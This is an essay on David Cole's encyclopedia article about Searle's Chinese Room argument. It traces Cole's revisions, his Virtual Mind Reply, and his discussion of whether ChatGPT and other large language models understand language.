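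In a 2014 review, Cole calls Rocco Gennaro's *The Consciousness Paradox* an "important work". Gennaro defends a higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it. If all thought required natural language, the theory would have the strange result that babies could not have conscious pains. Cole can avoid this result because he holds only that some thought requires natural language.

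## What does Cole's encyclopedia article say about Searle and language models?

Cole has been revising "The Chinese Room Argument," his account of the dispute, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first published it on 19 March 2004. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* recommends the article as a fuller professional account and dates a substantive revision to 23 October 2024. The article now gives 2025 as the year of Searle's death, so it has changed at least slightly since that revision.

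Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that funds work on AI, kept a copy of Cole's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article among its files on AI. The copy is dated 30 May 2016 and reproduces the April 2014 edition. Nothing on it shows what the organisation used it for.

### The argument in three steps

In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Cole reduces Searle's argument to three steps:

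1. If Strong AI is true, some program C gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run C and still not understand Chinese.
3. So Strong AI is false.

A "system" here can be a person who follows the program by hand. Until at least 2020, the second step was only that Searle could run a program for Chinese, which might not have been the program that produces understanding. Cole has since closed this gap by using the same letter for the program in both steps.

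Someone who accepts the second step can still reject the first, which assumes that, according to Strong AI, whatever runs the program understands. Cole points out that Schank was unclear about this. The title of a 1978 paper by Schank attributes understanding to the computer, but the text attributes it to the program. In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer (2009) wrote that he knew of only one detailed treatment of the argument's logic, by the philosopher Jack Copeland, and that Cole had addressed the logic briefly. Cole later added that the steps may be about what could happen rather than what does, and cited Shaffer on this.

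Cole sorts the replies to Searle by how much they concede. Some critics agree that running a conversation program creates no understanding, but think that a robot with cameras and limbs, or a computer that simulated a whole brain neuron by neuron, might understand. Others, including defenders of the System Reply and the Virtual Mind Reply, concede only that the man in the room doesn't understand. The rest concede nothing. They hold that the man might understand Chinese without knowing it, that the story is impossible, or that we should judge the room by its behaviour, as we judge other people.

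Cole conceded nothing to Searle in 1984, but by 1991 he had accepted that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. The article doesn't mention this change. The 2004 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hinted at it by describing the philosopher Larry Hauser's view that people can understand a language without being aware of it, and adding that Cole's 1984 paper made similar points. The current edition discusses Hauser's view without mentioning Cole.

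### Cole on his own reply

Cole describes his own papers in the third person, as he does everyone else's, and he has become more careful in doing so over time. In 2004 he wrote that Cole "develops the reply most extensively" and that Searle's failure to understand Chinese "shows nothing about the limits of AI". Both phrases were gone by the 2014 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. In that edition he still wrote, without attributing the view to anyone, that minds seem to be more abstract than the systems that realize them. By 2020 he had attributed this conclusion to himself by name.

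He has also changed how he explains the Virtual Mind Reply. In 2004 he compared a mind to a virtual machine. By 2014 he had dropped the comparison and was asking whether a running computer "creates understanding". His examples of virtual agents were video game characters and the assistants Siri and Cortana. These are easier to picture than an emulated processor, but they support the reply less well, because an emulated Z80 really runs Z80 programs, whereas a game character may only be scripted to seem clever.

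Cole has also moved an argument by John Haugeland from the System reply to the Virtual Mind Reply. Haugeland argued that Searle's failure to understand is irrelevant because Searle is only the implementer. Up to 2020, Cole summarised this as the claim that the larger system would understand. He now summarises it as the claim that "the implemented mind" would understand. Haugeland did write of implementing "another mind", so the new summary is defensible, but Cole still lists him among defenders of the System reply.

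Cole gives the critics less space. Penrose gets a paragraph, but of Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who defended Searle against the virtual mind theory in a published debate in 1992, Cole says only that he "scornfully dismisses such heroic resorts to metaphysics". Cole doesn't give Harnad's reasons, though he describes Harnad's other views at some length. He reports in one sentence that Christian Kaernbach tested the virtual mind theory in 2005 with negative results, and doesn't describe the test. Rapaport's reply to Cole, the closest examination of his argument, appears in neither the text nor the bibliography.

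The article is fair to Searle. Cole gives Searle's answers to the main replies and quotes a writer who thinks the argument did lasting damage to functionalism. He has also removed a paragraph, still there in 2020, that called Searle's inference unsound if the one who understands is not the man in the room. But a reader who relied on the article alone would underestimate the opposition to the Virtual Mind Reply.

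### Questioning ChatGPT

The 2020 edition mentioned Siri and Alexa but not large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage piece by piece. The current edition adds a section on advances in AI. Cole recalls that in 2001 Robert Damper called Searle's argument useless because a program that could converse like a person was still science fiction, an objection that has since lost its force.

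Cole contrasts language models with Schank's program, which its makers built by hand. Its output, a sentence or two about restaurants, rarely surprised them. A language model can produce many paragraphs that its programmers didn't anticipate. It isn't clear that this should trouble Searle, who meant his argument to cover any program, whatever its origin. The man in the room could in principle do a language model's arithmetic. If each piece of a word took a hundred billion multiplications and he did one a second, each piece would take him more than three thousand years. Daniel Dennett, whom Cole cites on this, thinks that anything so slow would not be intelligent. Tim Maudlin replies that slowness doesn't rule out thought.

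Cole reports two opinions on whether chatbots understand. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks they understand some of what they say, much as people understand quantum mechanics well enough to make predictions without knowing why the equations are as they are. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, says language models have learned to understand human language. Cole endorses neither opinion, but he says that if these systems can diagnose, argue and teach better than professionals, it looks like "sad sour grapes" to insist that they understand nothing.

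He also questioned ChatGPT in 2024. It answered that it understood English words, and it readily explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". When he asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT answered yes and said that it lacked genuine comprehension. Cole finds it paradoxical that the system "appears to understand that it doesn't understand", and notes that it had claimed the opposite minutes earlier. "So we are not there yet," he concludes. A system that argues that it understands nothing will not pass the Turing Test, in which a machine must pass for human in a typed conversation.

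ChatGPT's denial is weak evidence about what it could do even then. Companies train chatbots in how to describe themselves, so the denial may reflect a company's choice. ChatGPT also denied only that it understood "in the human sense", which is compatible with understanding words in some weaker sense. And by Cole's own account of virtual agents, the character that denied understanding is only one of those the system could produce, and another might have described itself differently.

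Cole expects that later systems may avoid such contradictions. The debate has continued since his revision. *Argumento da Sala Chinesa revisitado* (2025) re-examines Searle's argument in light of ChatGPT. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, reports that some people think language models have already passed the test but disagree about whether passing it is a sign of intelligence. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* quotes Cole's article on how much attention Searle's argument has received, then declares that language models have refuted the argument.

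Cole reaches a different conclusion. He imagines systems that use language as well as people in every context, but that a thought experiment still leads us to say don't really understand. Nobody could test for real understanding in that case, and it would add nothing to the purposes for which we use language. It would be "undetectable, causally inert, and irrelevant". Since 2004 he has made a similar argument about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if creatures that merely process information behave exactly like creatures that understand, selection can't favour understanding. The current edition adds the example of a robot companion that cheerfully accepts that an American philosopher proved it understands nothing, and suggests getting back to discussing Brontë.

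"Causally inert" goes too far. If one clock runs on a spring and another keeps the same time on a battery, the spring still moves the hands of its own clock. Understanding might likewise cause what people say even if something else causes what a chatbot says. Natural selection could then have favoured understanding because it was how brains happened to produce clever behaviour. Cole is more persuasive when he says that conversation alone could not reveal whether a speaker understands.

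### Meaning and consciousness

The later sections of the article discuss Searle's claim that syntax is not enough for meaning. Cole replies, as several other critics have, that a running computer is more than syntax, because it is a physical machine whose states cause one another. He cites a parody by Chalmers, in which a recipe is only syntax, syntax isn't enough to make anything crumbly, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Cole writes that if AI programmers are to get meaning, "they must get it from causality".

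Philosophers disagree about which causes matter. Some think that a state means "kiwi" because of its links to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". Others think it must have suitable links to actual kiwis. Cole doesn't apply this disagreement to language models, but it matters a lot for them. A model trained only on text has many links between words, but is connected to kiwis only through people who wrote about them. Dretske required a state to have the right history, which evolution or learning can provide. Cole notes that some artificial systems might acquire one by learning, but it is a further question whether learning to predict text is the right kind of learning.

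Searle distinguished the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of sentences, which are about something only because someone interprets them. Since 2020, Cole has added an example to the article that counts against this view. A photograph of Turing is about Turing even if someone thinks it shows another man. Similarly, when a robot's location causes it to produce the sentence "I am now in the clock-room", the sentence is about that robot, whatever anyone thinks it means. This reasoning would not apply to a chatbot that said it had eggs for breakfast, because no breakfast caused the answer.

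By 2010 Searle was describing his argument as proof that running a program is not enough for consciousness. Cole says the original argument doesn't directly support this. He adds that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness "might hold" that a program could create understanding without consciousness, and that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding language. This remark was in the 2014 edition but not in the first, and Cole doesn't say he holds the view himself. The remark is in some tension with his description of the minds in the Virtual Mind Reply as "the entities that understand and are conscious". If understanding can exist without consciousness, a program might create something that understands but isn't a mind in that sense.

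Cole takes no side on consciousness. He says that if it turns out to depend on the flow of information through networks of neurons, that will favour functionalism, and if it depends on lower-level biology, that will favour Searle. In his conclusion, he reports no consensus on whether the Chinese Room argument is sound. His examples of progress in AI there are still Siri and Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz in 2011, and the conclusion doesn't mention language models.

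### Which part of a chatbot would understand?

Cole now uses ChatGPT, instead of Siri and Cortana, as his example of a virtual agent. He uses it to illustrate how an agent can differ from the hardware and program that produce it, not to claim that it has a mind. But he attributes ChatGPT's answers to "the system", which proponents of the Virtual Mind Reply warn against doing. Olson's question about which thing would do the thinking has at least four possible answers here: the hardware, the model, the running conversation and the character.

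Cole's arguments count against the view that the speaker is the hardware. A company can move a conversation to another computer between replies, and the speaker carries on as before, just as the Chinese speaker would if someone took over from Searle. Cole also argues that if a computer were a mind, some minds would weigh six pounds and have stereo speakers. This is less convincing, because a human being weighs 150 pounds and thinks, even though it sounds odd to give a mind's weight.

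The model is the large set of numbers that training produces, and the rules for using them. It can generate an admirer of Mao in one conversation and a critic in another, so by the reasoning of the Kornese Room it can't hold both opinions. It has a better claim to understanding Chinese than to holding those opinions, because all its characters draw on the same numbers, whereas the two languages in the Kornese Room share no information. A character who claims to know no Chinese may come from a model that could answer in Chinese in the next line, much as a Chinese-speaking actor can play someone who doesn't speak the language. Perhaps the model has the linguistic ability, if anything does, and the characters have the opinions.

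If a user asks for a debate between the admirer and the critic, a single conversation can contain both, so the conversation can't be identical with either. The remaining answer, the character, fits Cole's view best. But the objection about a novelist's dialogue applies here too, because Cole's arguments offer no way to tell a character who understands from one who is only written as if he did.

The article doesn't discuss the risks of AI or how to govern it. The closest it comes is an example about blame, which was not in the 2014 edition. In the example, Searle, in his room, unknowingly operates a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo. Cole says Searle is not guilty of homicide, because he is not the agent who commits the acts.
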